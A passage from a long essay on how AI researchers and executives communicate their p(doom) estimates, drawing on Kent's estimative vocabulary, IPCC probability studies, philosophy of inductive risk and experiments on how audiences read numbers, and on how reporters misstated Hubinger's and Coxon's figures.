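Figdor, a philosopher and former journalist, points to a convention in news reporting. A reporter who writes "the IPCC said X" is sincere whether or not she believes X. The executive can likewise say that the company considers the risk manageable and that he personally is more worried. His role gives him a reason to keep quiet about his own view, but it doesn't entitle him to answer a question about that view with the company's phrases. Figdor's defense of sincerity applies to people who can speak without fear of reprisal, so a junior employee has a better excuse for insincerity than a chief executive.

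Under this argument, a person's public statements need only match her private ones. A researcher who is frightened but has never thought in percentages would meet this standard by saying that she is frightened. Whether someone that frightened should go on building AI is a separate question.

### What words hide

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the report, what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he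 recalls that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

The argument from this case is that a speaker who wants to convey how likely he thinks something is should choose an expression his audience will understand as he does. Even the experts who drafted "serious possibility" together understood it differently, and a number is much harder to misread. Wark's companion survey of intelligence vocabulary, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement about other terms.

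Kent tried to fix the problem by assigning numbers to words. He and a colleague began with eleven phrases, but the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions, so they settled on five.

| Kent's phrase | Chance | Range he allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

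On this chart, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade becomes "AI will almost certainly not kill everyone within a decade". That wording would not have shocked anyone on *Newsnight*, though it expresses the same estimate. Kent himself noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a writer who calls it "improbable" will sound more dismissive than he means to.

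The psychologist David Budescu has tested how ordinary readers understand such words in reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. The panel gives its probability words fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a chance of more than 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to put numbers on the probability words in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. The answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when readers could consult those meanings.

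*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reported a larger study, with 25 samples of people in 24 countries, reading in 17 languages. Participants estimated the probability each IPCC sentence was meant to convey, with a lower and an upper limit. The researchers randomly assigned them to see the sentences either with a separate table of meanings or with the numbers beside the words. According to a summary by Budescu (2016), the public in every sample took the probabilities to be much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Carnegie Mellon University, where one of the researchers worked, said that putting the numbers beside the words "considerably improved communication".

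When readers take "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean something closer to 50% than the writer meant, a researcher who puts extinction at 2% and calls it "very unlikely" could alarm them more than he intends. Kent had the opposite worry, that such words would reassure people too much. Budescu's experiments are better evidence than Kent's impression, although they concern the climate and not human extinction. Neither gives the researcher reason to expect readers to guess 2% from the words alone.

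Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I* reports that the panel changed its guidelines partly because of the 2009 study. After the 2014 study, N. H. Ravindranath, who helped draft one of the panel's summaries, saw no need for further changes. He told Verma, Howgego and Padma that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the existing descriptions and that none had raised a serious objection. But Kent's colleagues hadn't objected to "serious possibility" either, and people who misread a phrase usually don't know that they have.

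A better objection to using numbers for p(doom) comes from Kent himself, who wanted odds only where there was evidence to support them. He told analysts to call an important event "possible", without an adjective, if nobody could estimate its chances. He also described how officials got figures out of analysts who had none to give. They told the analysts that nobody expected perfect accuracy, that the analysts were the experts, and that otherwise they would have to ask someone who knew less. A researcher may face similar pressure when an interviewer keeps asking for her p(doom).

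If the chance of extinction from AI is as unknowable as Narayanan and Kapoor think, then under Kent's rule Hubinger should say only that extinction is possible. But Kent was just as critical of people who had reached a judgment and hid it behind a vague phrase. He wanted each judgment to be "unmistakably ours". Hubinger did have a judgment, however weak its basis, and saying only "possible" would have concealed it.

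### Letting other people question the figure

Two researchers who both call AI "very dangerous" appear to agree. If one then puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% and the other at 60%, they and their listeners can see the disagreement and argue about it.

The argument for openness is that people whose beliefs affect whether anyone builds superintelligence should put numbers on those beliefs, because outsiders should be able to question them. A number is easier to question than an adjective because outsiders can compare it with other people's numbers, ask what assumptions produced it and notice when it changes. If Hubinger says "over 10%" in 2026 and "4%" in 2028, a reporter can ask what he learned in between, but if he calls the risk "serious" both times, she won't know his estimate changed.

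This works only if both figures refer to the same outcome and period. Public scrutiny can also distort the figures researchers give. Moore describes the economist Andrea Prat's argument that investors do better judging fund managers by their returns than requiring them to explain their strategies. Managers who have to explain themselves tend to do what looks sensible to the client. Researchers who expect the public to inspect their p(doom) might similarly settle on a figure that sounds responsible, and nobody can correct for this by waiting for the results.

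Moore answers that citizens seldom judge experts on their own. They rely on what he calls "trust proxies", such as a parliamentary committee, a newspaper or a campaign group. During the AIDS epidemic, ACT UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and Moore thinks such challenges can improve the science. A committee could similarly challenge p(doom) estimates on behalf of people who will never read a technical argument, especially if speakers set out the steps in their reasoning, as Carlsmith did.

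### Who should weigh the stakes

Philosophers of science had a related dispute in the 1950s, over whether scientists should give probabilities or conclusions. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison needs much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't faulty. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. According to Elabbar, most now agree that nobody can justify a standard of evidence without appealing to values, though they still disagree about whether the standard should vary.

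Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let the people who have to act decide what to do.

Suppose that banning a technology would completely remove the risk of a catastrophe. Nora thinks the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as giving up the technology, so she favours a ban if the probability is above 1%. Omar hopes the technology will cure most diseases, so he thinks the catastrophe would be only five times as bad as giving it up, which makes his threshold 20%. If a scientist tells them the probability is 10%, Nora will favour the ban and Omar will oppose it, and both will have used the scientist's estimate. If the scientist tells them only that the risk is unacceptable, he has applied his own threshold without telling them what it is.

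This is a good reason for a speaker to give a number as well as a warning. But Rudner had anticipated this argument, and held that a scientist who says the probability is 10% has accepted the claim that 10% is the right probability, and has had to decide whether the evidence for that claim is good enough. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain has an attitude to the rain, and needn't have reached any conclusion about the number.

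That answer is more convincing about what someone thinks than about what he publishes. Even if Hubinger's credence isn't a value judgment, he had to make two before posting it: whether his guess was firm enough to share, and whether a false alarm would do more harm than silence.

The dispute also helps to separate reports of belief from claims about the world. "I believe there is a 10% chance" is true if the speaker believes it. To claim "The risk is 10%", he needs evidence that would give other informed people a reason to adopt the same figure. If a colleague says "I believe 1%", both belief reports can be true. But if he says the risk is 10% and she says it is 1%, and they mean the same event and have the same evidence, at least one of them has made a mistake.

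If someone asks Hubinger how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is and he chooses to answer, honesty requires him to say what he believes. It never requires him to state as fact that "the risk is 10%", and the weakness of the evidence is a strong reason not to. Even if he says "I believe", he should still give his reasons, because listeners will reasonably assume that the head of alignment research has some.

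### Misleading people for their own good

Besides the example of the dissenting spokeswoman, John's case against openness draws on emails between climate scientists that someone made public in 2009. The scientists had written about withholding data and keeping critics' papers out of a report. Moore says that closer inspection revealed nothing like fraud, but the emails looked damning to the many people who have an idealized picture of how scientists work. John concludes that showing people how experts reach their conclusions can make them reject conclusions that are true.

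John accepts honesty as a default, but thinks an institution may depart from it to bring people to a true belief, for instance by giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports. He calls this "well-leading", as opposed to misleading. Figdor recounts his example of a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the sheep and shouts that a pack is attacking, because that will bring the villagers. But John thinks scientists shouldn't engage in "wishful speaking", which is presenting claims that aren't well established to serve some other purpose.

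Someone asked for a p(doom) could be tempted to well-lead in either direction. A worried researcher who believes 5% might say 30% to get a law passed, and an executive who also believes 5% might say "tiny" to prevent panic. John's limit seems to rule out both, since neither claim is well established, whereas the shepherd in his example has seen a wolf.

*Educational Falsehoods* (Lepoutre 2025) builds on John's argument and faces the same difficulty. It defends some deliberate inaccuracies that help the public understand science, such as a climate panel member keeping quiet about an unusual estimate so that the panel can present a united view. This can bring people closer to what the evidence strongly supports. The evidence does not strongly support any particular probability of extinction from AI, so an expert who misrepresents his own estimate cannot bring people closer to a better-supported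 one.

Moore adds that well-leading works only if the speaker doesn't admit to it and the audience already trusts him. AI companies don't have that trust. Solnit saw in the reaction to Coxon's thread that many people deeply distrust everyone in the industry. Figdor objects that deceiving people for their own good is as disrespectful as deceiving them for another purpose, and Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

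It is less clear that openness makes people trust experts more. Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) argues that trust erodes when people suspect someone is withholding information from them for their own good. *Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. Hubinger's news was bad, so his openness may have lowered trust. But if Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence, people who learn this should trust it less with one, and a speaker who kept their trust by hiding this would not have earned it.

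Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer set a stricter standard in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014). They propose five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process, and a statement of how uncertain the conclusions are. They let scientists trade some of these off against one another, but not honesty, which they call "intrinsic to science" in a passage Lepoutre quotes.

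IPBES's *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface* discusses the climate panel's 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which is caused by the expansion of warming oceans, the melting of mountain glaciers and the disintegration of ice sheets. Scientists were so unsure about the ice sheets that the panel published incomplete figures, which may have led some readers to underestimate the danger. An AI company would risk misleading readers in the same way if it published careful estimates of the risk from present models but said nothing about superintelligence because nobody can measure that risk. Hubinger avoided this by saying that he thought the present risk was low but the future risk was not.

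Judged by the five principles, his posts do well on honesty, as far as anyone can tell, and fairly well on precision, since he named an outcome and a period. They do worse on process, because he explained what worried him but not how he got from there to 10%. He also said little about his uncertainty, since "over 10%" could mean 11% or 90%.

### A number or a clear warning

Paul Christiano gave a warning without a number in September 2026, the week he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios quotes him as writing that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and that "most people could die". He does not seem to have softened his view to sound sensible. He stated the condition and the outcome, and "expects" suggests he puts the chance of losing control at more than half if that condition is met.

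This satisfies the sincerity argument, which would require a number only if leaving it out gave a false impression of his view. It also largely satisfies the right to know. But to decide about a ban, Nora and Omar would also need to know how likely he thinks it is that people will build superintelligence without better alignment, and whether "could die" means one chance in twenty or four in five. Coxon's statement that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" is even less informative, since someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could say it truthfully.

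People therefore have a right to know roughly how large AI's makers think the risk is. An asteroid could also kill everyone by the end of the decade, so knowing that a catastrophe is possible isn't enough for people who have to decide whether to tolerate AI. They need to know if its builders mean one chance in a million or one in ten. They don't need a more exact figure, and a researcher who has never formed an estimate has no duty to invent one.

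In 2023 Leike said he would probably put his own figure between 10% and 90%, which comes close to meeting this need. The range is too wide to settle Omar's choice, but it shows that Leike considered the danger neither negligible nor certain, and that would be enough for Nora.

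## How listeners take a number for a finding

Leike's range of 10% to 90% helps Nora only if she understands that it is a guess. Suppose she hears "over 10%" on the news from the man who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and concludes that Anthropic has worked out the odds. She has assumed that the percentage comes from some method, that a person with his job must be good at that method, and that the colleagues who agree with him have checked the result. These assumptions are sensible for most percentages she hears from experts, but wrong for p(doom). However, there is less evidence that listeners reason this way than critics of stating p(doom) in public suggest.

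### From a percentage to a method

The software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that anyone who states a probability implies that they have both expertise and evidence. He contrasts Hubinger with the epidemiologists in the COVID debates, who could study populations, compare earlier outbreaks and rely on well-tested biology. Nobody has anything similar for extinction by AI. Gold accepts that private probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs, but he objects to publishing one to people who will assume it is based on data.

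Listeners don't always take a percentage for a finding. If a friend says she is 90% sure she locked the door, nobody expects her to have data. But if a fire chief says there is a 10% chance that a block of flats will collapse, the residents will assume that someone has inspected the building. Hubinger wrote "I personally think", as the friend might, but his job made his estimate sound more like the fire chief's.

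A single number also leaves out how much the speaker knows. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgment is true from an analyst's confidence in reaching it. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads can be very confident in that figure. She may also give each of two strangers a 50% chance of winning a chess match, but with no confidence in that figure.

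An actuary's 10% and Hubinger's 10% look the same in a headline. Lohn (2026) says in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that experts' guesses may still be the best evidence available. That is a fair reason to ask Hubinger, but Nora needs to know that his 10% is a guess.

### Whose expertise the question needs

The data journalist Amanda Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), she argues that when a well-known expert gives a figure, his reputation takes the place of data, so the public must trust him without being able to check his method. People often have good reason to trust an expert's hunch. A surgeon's hunch about a tumour is worth having because she has seen hundreds of tumours and learned what happened to the patients. But Hubinger earned his reputation by studying how to align AI, which has given him no comparable practice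 at predicting extinction.

Gold points out that Hubinger graduated in 2019 and that neither he nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. He thinks people like them know a lot about alignment but lack broad experience of computing, biology, infrastructure, government and how complex systems fail. Talking Points Memo reports a similar complaint from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who says most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields it would come from.

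Their youth is the weaker objection. Hinton has worked on neural networks for decades, and he found Hubinger's figure reasonable. The missing knowledge matters more, as an invented example shows. Suppose an alignment researcher reaches his p(doom) by multiplying four guesses about the next decade:

| Guess, supposing those above it come true | Alignment researcher | After he consults others |
|---|---|---|
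| Someone builds superintelligence | 50% | 50% |
| Its makers fail to align it | 60% | 60% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 70% | 20% |
| It kills every human, not just many | 50% | 5% |
| **Result** | **10.5%** | **0.3%** |

In the last column, he takes the third figure from a historian of how governments handle disasters and the fourth from a biologist who thinks it would be extremely hard to kill everyone. Neither questioned his judgment about alignment, the only part on which he is an authority. Their figures still lowered his total by a factor of 35, and other advisers' figures could have raised it.

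He could reply that the biologist knows about natural diseases and human weapons, while a superintelligence might find ways to kill that no biologist has imagined. That is reasonable, but it means nobody, including him, is an expert on the fourth guess.

Skill at forecasting is different from knowledge of a subject. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) studied the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers to forecast world events for a US intelligence research agency. Its superforecasters were good with numbers and knew a fair amount about foreign policy, but they weren't necessarily specialists. They drew on many kinds of information and adapted their approach to each question. Such a forecaster might combine the views of the historian, the biologist and the alignment researcher better than any of the three could. But the project's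 forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and Hubinger was looking a decade ahead.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which many AI experts were highly skilled at machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Those who knew least about safety also worried least. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. Either way, being an AI expert does not by itself show that someone's p(doom) deserves attention, whether the figure is Hubinger's "over 10%" or LeCun's "below 0.01%".

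The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public has learned to defer to the wrong people. In Prospect, he argues that the AI industry has been free to set the terms of the debate, partly because politicians and journalists are poorly equipped to question technologists. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". On this account, reporters believe industry insiders whether they predict wonders or disaster, and ignore outside critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Bender wants many more kinds of expertise in the discussion.

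Ball and Bender have a good case for inviting historians, biologists and linguists to question the figure, but these guests might not be able to produce a better one. A linguist can explain why she doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, and a listener can weigh her reasons, but she has no more data on extinction than Hubinger has.

His title may also impress people less than Ball fears. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compares how American adults see AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general, using surveys from 2023 to 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI scientists' work was causing unintended consequences. Someone who holds that view may distrust Hubinger's employer and still believe his warning.

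### When colleagues agree

People following the news in September 2026 heard several well-placed people back Coxon and Hubinger, but most of these supporters weren't confirming the figure. Two Anthropic colleagues, Benton and Marks, supported a claim about what people in the industry believe, which they were in a good position to know. But a hundred researchers can truthfully confirm that they are all afraid without adding evidence that the danger is as large as they think.

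Hinton endorsed the figure, but Derbyshire had put it in her question. If a doctor asks a colleague whether a blurred X-ray might show a fracture, the colleague's "yes" is some evidence, but weaker than if he had noticed the fracture without a hint. A clear second image would be much stronger evidence than his "yes", but nothing comparable exists for p(doom).

Shendruk's claim that combining expert predictions only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number" is too sweeping, because averaging can reduce error. Suppose each colleague's estimate is typically wrong by ten percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of four estimates will typically be wrong by five points, and the average of a hundred by only one. If they have read the same arguments and work in the same offices, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. With a correlation of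 0.5 between any two people's errors, averaging a hundred estimates reduces the typical error only to about seven points. If everyone has made the same mistake, averaging won't remove it.

Pooling forecasts can work very well. The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament by combining many people's forecasts and, as Friedman and colleagues explain, giving more weight to people who had forecast well before. Nobody can weight p(doom) estimates that way, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

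The agreement also came partly from reporters' choice of whom to quote. Shendruk notes that no group's median in the 2022 persuasion tournament was above 4.75%. A listener who had heard from all the participants would be unlikely to conclude that the experts had settled on 10%.

### What experiments show about numbers

Gold says that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate. He doesn't test this psychological claim, but researchers have tested several related ones, usually with stocks, prices or military operations.

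People seem to mistake confidence for knowledge. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme probabilities than his record justified. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think he knew more. In the third experiment, they also credited him with more correct judgments.

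The experiments suggest that extreme numbers impress people more than moderate ones. If the same is true of p(doom), Yampolskiy, at 99.999999%, and LeCun, at below 0.01%, benefit most, and Hubinger's 10% should sound fairly tentative. The experiments can't show that a number impresses people more than a phrase, because both advisers gave probabilities.

Exact figures can have a similar effect. *Show Me the Numbers*, a 2014 paper by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, reports two experiments on this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, volunteers thought someone who answered a geography question with "20.85 miles" was more confident than someone who answered "21 miles". In a game based on *The Price Is Right*, they preferred to take advice from people who had suggested prices like $63 rather than from people who had suggested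 $60. Neither Buterin nor Hubinger had measured anything, but by the same logic Buterin's 12% should sound better informed than Hubinger's 10%.

The most direct test of whether numbers make guesses look rigorous comes from national security. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council said it had left percentages out of its judgments on Iraq because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this concern with 407 security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 people online. In one experiment, participants read about proposals such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw the chances in words, such as "likely", and others as percentages, such as 65%.

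Percentages made people less ready to act and more interested in waiting for more information, the opposite of what we would expect if percentages created an illusion of rigour. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostages, average support for the rescue was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers. Support for waiting rose from 3.14 with words to 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are a little under half a standard deviation, which psychologists would call moderate. Online participants' support for action fell by 0.45 points across all the proposals. In a second group of 208 officials it fell by 0.10, which could easily be chance.

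This is good evidence against the idea that a percentage always makes people reckless, but it doesn't apply well to Hubinger's post. Everyone who read the hostage story learned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, a caveat that headlines about p(doom) tend to omit.

The two versions may also have conveyed different odds. One group read that the raid was "unlikely" to hurt civilians, and the other read that the chance was 35%. An earlier review, which the researchers cite, found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The officials who saw numbers may have been more cautious because they thought the raid was more dangerous. It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI. One person might respond to "10%" by wanting to stop AI development, and another by wanting better evidence before the government restricts it.

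Asking for a number can also change the answer. In the same researchers' second experiment, people estimated the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true, some in percentages and others by choosing from seven phrases. Those who used percentages gave estimates further from 50%, and their error scores were 14% worse among officials and 11% worse among online participants. The weakest estimators accounted for most of the difference, and the better half of each group did about as well with either method. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the judgments of national security officials, 1,894 of whom took part in the research. An interviewer who presses an untrained guest for a percentage may therefore get a more extreme view than the guest would have expressed in words.

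### Admitting uncertainty

A speaker could try to prevent the misunderstanding by saying how unsure he is, but he may fear that people will stop listening. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) report 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People didn't think less of advisers for giving a probability or a range of outcomes, though they did think less of advisers who said they were "not sure". When they had to choose, they more often picked the adviser whose advice was uncertain. In their later studies (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), participants were generally more inclined to adopt a forecast when it came with a confidence interval.

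*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective people see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. According to *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, climate scientists can gain credibility by expressing uncertainty about their predictions, within limits.

These results are less reassuring about p(doom) than they seem. If Hubinger said "between 5% and 30%", listeners might find him more persuasive because a range looks calculated. They would then be taking his uncertainty as further evidence of a method he doesn't have.

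Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured how admitting uncertainty affects trust. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw a single number. Others also saw a range, or a statement that the number was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings, where higher scores mean more uncertainty or more trust.

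| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number alone | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The number and a range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The number and the sentence | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust. The sentence reduced trust in the number by three-quarters of a standard deviation, a large effect, and trust in the writers by about a quarter. The effect on trust in the writers didn't reappear in the second experiment. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) again compared a number with and without a range, using COVID statistics and 10,519 people. The range slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source.

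A statistics office would prefer the range, because its unemployment figure comes from a careful survey and deserves trust. P(doom) deserves much less trust, so the sentence that most reduced trust in the unemployment figure could be the better choice for Hubinger. It might reduce his personal credibility a little, or not at all.

Van der Bles and colleagues also found that doubling or halving the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. If people treat p(doom) the same way, they will think "8% to 12%" and "1% to 60%" are about equally uncertain. They may do better with percentages, since most people know that 60% is a lot and few know whether 70,000 unemployed people is. All these experiments concerned past or present facts that someone had measured or estimated from data, not forecasts of something that has never happened.

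### Whether 10% is too precise

Hubinger can fairly reply that "over 10%" isn't precise, since it is a round number with no upper limit. Serious forecasters also use round numbers. Of the Good Judgment Project's 888,328 forecasts, 49% were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five. The charge of spurious precision fits Yampolskiy much better, since 99.999999% implies that he can tell a one-in-100-million chance of survival from a one-in-a-million chance.

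He can add that a vague phrase would have hidden his estimate. Friedman and colleagues measured how much such vagueness reduces accuracy by rounding each tournament forecast to the middle of the range that a phrase covers and recalculating its error. The average error score rose by 31% with only two categories, roughly "likely" and "unlikely", and by 12% with three. Superforecasters' error scores rose far more, because the rounding erased distinctions they had been drawing.

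The average loss was only 0.7%, however, with the seven phrases that US intelligence analysts now use. A carefully defined vocabulary therefore preserves nearly everything that ordinary forecasters know, at least about events a few months away. It works less well for small risks. "Remote" covers 0% to 14% on an older American scale of seven equal steps, so Hubinger and LeCun would have had to use the same word for figures that differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

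Giving a round number answers the complaint about precision but not Gold's. When Nora hears "10%", she can't tell whether the speaker rounded a count or a feeling, and she is likely to judge by the speaker's job.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the p(doom) that an AI expert gives and measured how listeners interpret it. A simple version would show people the same news story with "over 10%", "a serious risk" or "over 10%, but that is a guess", and attribute the claim to either the head of alignment at an AI company or an unnamed programmer. The researchers would then ask readers where they thought the claim had come from. Until someone does this, Gold's account of how the public heard Hubinger is a plausible conjecture.

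The closest studies tested instead whether stories about AI threatening humanity's existence distract people from the harms it causes now. Political scientists in Zurich compared such stories with stories about current harms in three experiments with 10,800 participants, according to Neuroscience News.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 people who answered both surveys at the Harvard event ended with a median estimate of 70%. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Newcomers may be easier to persuade, but they had heard a talk, a debate and a question session, so nobody can say what effect any single number had. Nate Soares co-wrote both the study and the book that the event was about.

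An informal AI Impacts poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), came closer. Americans gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments and gave it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates. This may not count against Gold, because, as a reader of the results noticed, the text put the typical expert's figure at around 5%. The participants' median before reading was 11%, so many of them may have moved towards the experts.

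The poll is weak evidence because it had roughly 45 people per argument, and because participants found a decoy argument about AI making music more compelling than most of the real ones. But if the reader was right, people treat an expert's p(doom) as information, and an unsupported low figure can reassure them as easily as a high one can frighten them.

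## Saying what the number refers to, and what interviews and posts leave out

A listener who knows that "over 10%" is a guess still needs to know what outcome it refers to, what period it covers, any conditions it depends on, what the speaker expects people to do about the danger, and whether the figure is the speaker's own impression or has already been adjusted towards other people's. Speakers seldom give all five pieces of information, and reporters often leave out some of what the speakers did give.

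### One researcher, several true answers

Suppose Maya, an invented researcher, sees a 50% chance that someone will build superintelligence within ten years. If someone does, she sees a 40% chance that humans will lose control of it, and if they lose control, a 50% chance that everyone will die. She can truthfully give any of these answers:

| Question | Calculation | Maya's answer |
|---|---|---|
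| If someone builds superintelligence within ten years, will humans lose control of it? | Her own estimate | 40% |
| Will someone build it within ten years, and will humans lose control of it? | 0.5 × 0.4 | 20% |
| If someone builds it within ten years, will everyone die? | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Will someone build it within ten years, and will everyone die as a result? | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 10% |

Two of Maya's answers are 20%, but they mean different things. One includes futures in which machines rule but everybody survives, and the other is conditional on an invention that she thinks may not arrive. A reader told only that "Maya's p(doom) is 20%" can't tell which she meant.

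Even her 10% is probably too high as an answer to "Will AI kill everyone within ten years?", because someone could build a superintelligence in the ninth year and lose control of it in the twelfth. If she gave no period, hardly anything could prove her wrong. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, was at least open about giving no period in 2024, when he put his p(doom) at 50% "given an undefined time period", in a statement reprinted in *If Anyone Builds It*.

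Maya's estimates also depend on what she expects governments to do. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of a treaty against building superintelligence. She puts the chance that someone will build it within ten years at 10% with a treaty and 60% without one, which gives a weighted average of her original 50% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60%). If the treaty changes nothing else, her estimate of the chance of extinction is 2% with it and 12% without it. A voter deciding whether to support the treaty needs those two figures much more than the combined 10%.

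In a footnote, *If Anyone Builds It* calls it "defeatist" to give a single probability instead of one for each way society might respond. One person may have a high p(doom) because she thinks nobody can prevent the catastrophe, and another because she thinks people can prevent it but won't. If most worried people hold the second view and the public hears the first, their pessimism could help cause an avoidable disaster.

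Low figures can also depend on the assumption that people will act to prevent a catastrophe. The founder of 15.ai explained an estimate of under 1% by saying "I expect humanity will always find ways to intervene". Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, has said he is optimistic about p(doom) but conceded that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he argued that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. His optimism depends on people rallying, but they have less reason to do so if they hear only that he is optimistic.

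The last piece of information is how far the speaker has deferred to others. Hinton's own impression was above 50%, but he adjusted it to 10% to 20% to account for other people's views. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes only the higher figure, so its readers don't learn about the lower one.

Someone who can consult only one expert may prefer the adjusted figure, but someone combining several experts' views needs their own impressions, because otherwise some opinions count twice. Suppose three researchers' impressions are 60%, 6% and 6%, which average 24%. If the first has already lowered her figure to 24% out of respect for the other two, the average of their public figures is 12%.

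### From a post to a headline

In his post, Hubinger specified the outcome and time period his figure referred to, and he used the word "personally" to mark it as his own. Many reporters changed the claim, even though they could read the full post.

The period was the easiest part to confuse. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's "next decade" most naturally means the ten years to September 2036. Shendruk quotes Hubinger accurately but then restates his words as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* made the opposite swap, saying Coxon had warned about the next decade before quoting what he had actually written.

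Moving the deadline by a few years greatly changes what a 10% estimate means. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance of extinction by September 2036 would imply only about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 would imply about 22% over the full ten years, so "by 2030" roughly doubles the danger Hubinger described. The real risk is unlikely to be so even, since he worries about machines that nobody has built yet.

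Coxon also gave different dates for different outcomes. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he told the Wall Street Journal that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". A careless reader could combine this with his earlier post and conclude that he expected everyone to be dead by the end of 2027.

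Some writers credited Hubinger's number to Coxon. The French-language Canadian newspaper L'Express reported that Coxon was convinced there was a 10% probability of AI killing all humans within ten years. The Observation Deck's *The contagion of fear* (2026), a blog post by a computer engineer, describes Coxon as making the claim and Hubinger as agreeing. The post also objects that Coxon is no expert on infrastructure, bioweapons or extinction. That is a reasonable complaint about Coxon's warning, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger's estimate.

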